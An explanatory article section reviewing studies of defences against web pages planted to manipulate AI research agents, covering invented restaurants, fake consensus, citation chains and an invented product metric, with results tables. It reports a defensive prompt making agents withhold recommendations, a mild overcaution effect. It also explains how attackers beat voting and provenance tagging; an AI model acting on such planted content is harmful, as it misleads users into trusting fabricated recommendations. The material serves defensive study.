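SCI-Defense, a study that Luo and colleagues cite, found that perplexity filters, safety classifiers and paraphrasing caught none of the attacks that relied on the meaning of the text.

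A modern language model could instead read each snippet and judge whether it looked like manipulation. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many extra model calls this would take but did not test how accurate the judgements would be. Checking only the user-generated pages would add 1.4 to 5.3 calls per question, or 7% to 11% more than the systems already make. Checking every page would add 33% to 61%.

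Screening seems affordable, at least for user-generated pages. Accuracy is the bigger problem, because the sentence recommending Sol Azteca would be normal if the restaurant existed. A screening model would have to look the restaurant up, and even that wouldn't expose a real restaurant that had paid for the comment. The researchers also considered training a small classifier, but say that no suitable set of labelled examples exists. They warn that a classifier would lag behind new techniques and would discard some honest comments just for naming a brand.

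### Letting the sources vote

Other defences try to limit the effect of each page, since some planted text will get through. In robust aggregation, the model answers the question from each source separately, and a program then combines the answers. RobustRAG (Xiang and colleagues, 2024) does this for closed document stores. According to Luo and colleagues, it can guarantee a robust answer as long as the number of planted passages stays below a known limit.

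Suppose an agent retrieves ten sources, one of them planted, to find out when 6 Nimmt! first appeared. If the nine genuine sources give 1994 and the planted one gives 1998, the correct answer wins by nine votes to one. When all ten sources give a date, the attacker needs five of them for a tie and six to win. But if only three genuine sources mention the date, three planted ones are enough for a tie.

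Now suppose the question is where to eat Mexican food near Austin, and each of the nine genuine sources names three restaurants. The votes might look like this:

| Restaurant | Sources that name it |
|---|---|
| Matt's El Rancho | 6 |
| Suerte | 4 |
| El Naranjo | 3 |
| 14 other real restaurants | 1 each |
| Sol Azteca, which is invented | 1 |

Requiring a strict majority of sources keeps out Sol Azteca but leaves only one restaurant on the list. Requiring two sources leaves three. A longer list has to include restaurants that only one source names, which lets in Sol Azteca along with the other 14.

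Voting works better for the date because only one answer is right, so the genuine sources agree and a single different answer stands out. A question about restaurants has many good answers, so genuine sources name different places, and a mention in only one source doesn't make a place suspicious.

The difference grows when the attacker controls several sources. With two, Sol Azteca meets the two-source rule and overtakes 14 real restaurants. With four, it at least ties with Suerte, although the correct date would still win by six votes to four. Planted pages that support one another, as in HAE-GEO and SearchGEO, directly attack the assumption that most sources are honest.

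Repeated searching weakens the assumption further. Luo and colleagues point out that the guarantees cover only one round of retrieval. If an agent runs a follow-up search for an invented product's name, a vote among the results could favour the product by a wide margin.

### Telling the agent to be careful

Developers can add a defensive prompt without changing how the agent works. In SearchGEO, Chen and colleagues based one on guidance from OWASP, a software security foundation. The prompt instructed the model to rank evidence by source type, check that websites were authentic, accept a claim only if two or three independent sources supported it, and treat everything from the web as potentially hostile. They tested it on three of the more vulnerable models.

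They also ran the same three models inside OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, with its default instructions and tools. The comparison shows how much the software around a model can affect how often attacks succeed, although OpenClaw isn't a defence. The table gives attack success rates for all six attacks together and for the three strongest.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Defensive prompt | OpenClaw |
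|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | All attacks | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| | False authority | 27.3% | 25.0% | 59.1% |
| | False consensus | 72.7% | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| | Citation chain | 65.9% | 68.2% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | All attacks | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| | False authority | 22.7% | 18.2% | 11.4% |
| | False consensus | 34.1% | 13.6% | 22.7% |
| | Citation chain | 61.4% | 45.5% | 40.9% |
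| MiniMax M2.7 | All attacks | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |
| | False authority | 25.0% | 4.5% | 15.9% |
| | False consensus | 29.5% | 6.8% | 18.2% |
| | Citation chain | 45.5% | 25.0% | 43.2% |

The prompt lowered the overall rate on all three models, by about two-thirds on MiniMax M2.7 but only about a fifth on Gemini 3 Flash. Nearly half of Gemini's improvement came from claims hidden in the page's code; these claims no longer worked at all. Citation chains succeeded on one more question than before.

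The citation chain may have survived so well because its three pages seem to satisfy the instruction to find two or three independent sources. The prompt may also have lowered the success rates partly by making the models less likely to recommend anything.

OpenClaw reduced the attacks' overall success rate on DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7 but raised it slightly on Gemini 3 Flash. On Gemini, the false authority attack succeeded on 26 of the 44 questions, up from 12, and the citation chain attack on 35, up from 29. Chen and colleagues did not find out which part of OpenClaw caused this.

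To make the comparison fair, the researchers also had to instruct OpenClaw explicitly to search. Without that instruction, Gemini searched in only 29% of cases and MiniMax in 0.3%. OpenClaw might therefore have looked much safer in this test without the instruction, but it would usually have answered from memory.

### Four defences against an invented criterion

Luo and colleagues tested four defences against agenda seeding, in which the attacker invents a criterion for comparing products. They carried out 3,520 runs in an offline sandbox. For each of 20 product categories, they made up five products and scored them on four ordinary criteria. One product led on three of the criteria and was clearly the best, while the attacker's product ranked third.

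The attacker added three pages. One was a buying guide that agreed with the usual recommendations but also described an invented measure that most reviews supposedly overlooked, such as a "Transient Load Stability Index" for portable power stations. The guide didn't mention the attacker's product. The other two, a laboratory report and a technical explanation, were about the measure and showed the attacker's product far ahead on it.

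The agent began with three searches, took notes, and wrote its own follow-up searches for two more rounds. It ranked the attacker's product first in 16% of reports with the full collection of pages, and in 28% with two-thirds of the genuine pages about the product removed. With three pages that simply called the product the best, the rates were 0% and 6% respectively. Adding instructions to the model at the end of those pages changed the rates to 5% and 1%.

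The agents almost always read and cited the promotional pages, but sided with the larger number of genuine pages that disagreed. This informal voting couldn't work against the invented measure, because no genuine page mentioned that measure. The attacker had created a data void about how to judge the products, even though plenty had been written about the products themselves.

Over 96% of the reports mentioned the measure, but the models gave it different weight. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mentioned it in every report and ranked the attacker's product first or second in 7.5% of them. Qwen3.8-Flash ranked the attacker's product first or second in 48.8% of its reports.

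The table shows how the defences did on these two models. Each percentage comes from 160 runs. "Best product first" is the share of reports that ranked the right product first.

| Defence | Best product first, no attack | Best product first, attack | Attacker's product first | Later search named the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73.1% | 20.0% | 75.6% |
| Injection detection | 100% | 73.1% | 20.0% | 75.6% |
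| Query anchoring | 100% | 75.0% | 20.0% | 54.4% |
| Verification prompt | 86.2% | 66.2% | 8.8% | 56.9% |
| Provenance tagging | 100% | 78.1% | 15.0% | 74.4% |

**Injection detection** used a second model to read the pages and discard any that contained commands to an AI. This stopped every prompt injection that would otherwise have succeeded and removed no genuine pages. It did nothing against agenda seeding, because those pages contained no commands. It also increased the text that the models had to process by about 69%.

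**Query anchoring** drops the follow-up searches least similar to the user's question, on the assumption that an attack will draw the agent away from that question. An earlier study, FORGE, reduced the share of infected research from 38.5% to 18.3% this way, though on only ten questions. In the later study, the filter removed 39% of the searches for the invented measure and 9% of ordinary follow-up searches. No similarity threshold separated the two groups well, because a search about the stability of a power station is a sensible follow-up to a question about power stations. The agent also often found the attacker's pages in its first round, before there were any follow-up searches to filter.

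A stricter way to protect the agent's plan is to set it before the agent reads anything from outside. CaMeL and similar systems do this, and they can stop a web page from making an agent send an email or run a command. This would help a coding agent that finds a malicious README. But a research agent has to change its plan as it learns more, so Luo and colleagues conclude that these systems can't protect the direction of its research.

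The verification prompt was the only defence that helped a lot. On a third model, Kimi K3, it reduced the attacker's success from 30% to zero, although in only 20 runs. But the prompt told the agent to be suspicious of measures and rankings that came from only a few sources, which closely describes this attack. A developer who didn't know about the attack in advance would probably write something more general.

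The prompt also made the agents less likely to name a first choice. They named none in 12.5% of runs without an attack, although the sandbox always had a clear winner, and in 22.5% of runs under attack. Luo and colleagues conclude that the prompt worked mainly by producing fewer conclusions, not better ones. That is a little harsh, because among the reports that did make a choice under attack, about 85% chose the best product, compared with 73% without the prompt. Someone about to spend money may also prefer no recommendation to a planted one. Still, the conclusion fits Luo and colleagues' summary of HAE-GEO, where defensive prompts led agents to check more but seldom to correct a claim they had already accepted.

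**Provenance tagging**, the researchers' own method, looks for a named concept in a follow-up search and counts how many of the websites read so far have mentioned it. If only one has, it labels the pages found through that search and tells the agent not to base its conclusion on them alone. Pages found by searching for an invented measure will all discuss it, so they are poor evidence that the measure matters.

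The tagging did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack, and it lowered the attacker's successes from 32 runs to 24. It could not prevent more because it applied in only 21% of the attacked runs. In the others, the agent had often found the pages directly or had already seen the measure on two websites.

The researchers then tried an attacker who knew about the defence. This attacker put the buying guide on two websites instead of one and dropped the technical explanation to stay at three pages. The attack succeeded 18.8% of the time without the defence and 17.5% with it, so the defence did little against an attacker who avoided the tagging. Luo and colleagues suggest looking at links between publishers, the history of each page and the date when a claim first appeared, as well as counting websites, but they did not test this.

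Because the sandbox was so small, the results are better evidence of why each defence failed than of how often it would fail on the live web.

### Checking the finished report

The last chance to catch planted text is in the report itself, for example by checking whether each citation supports its sentence. This check would have caught the OmniThink report that cited two rival restaurants' websites for its praise of Sol Azteca, but not the Co-STORM report, which correctly cited the Reddit thread containing the planted sentence.

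Zhang and colleagues tested whether manipulated reports look different from clean ones. They compared each report that named an invented item with the clean report for the same question, using a score that is close to 1 when two texts have nearly the same meaning. These pairs averaged 0.86 to 0.89, while pairs of clean reports on the same topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80. On average, then, a manipulated report resembled its clean version more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled one another.

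This happened because the attack changed so little. A report of around 500 words gained about one sentence, in the agent's own style, and the rest was much the same. The comparison also exaggerates the similarity somewhat, because the pairs of clean reports answered different questions. Two clean reports on the same question would be a fairer standard.

Even a more sensitive comparison would need a clean version of each report. The researchers had one because they controlled the attack, but a company that could produce a report it knew to be clean would give that one to the user.

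It could, however, run the research with and without user-generated pages and compare the restaurants named in the two reports instead of the reports' overall meaning. Sol Azteca would then stand out, but so would every good restaurant mentioned only on Reddit.
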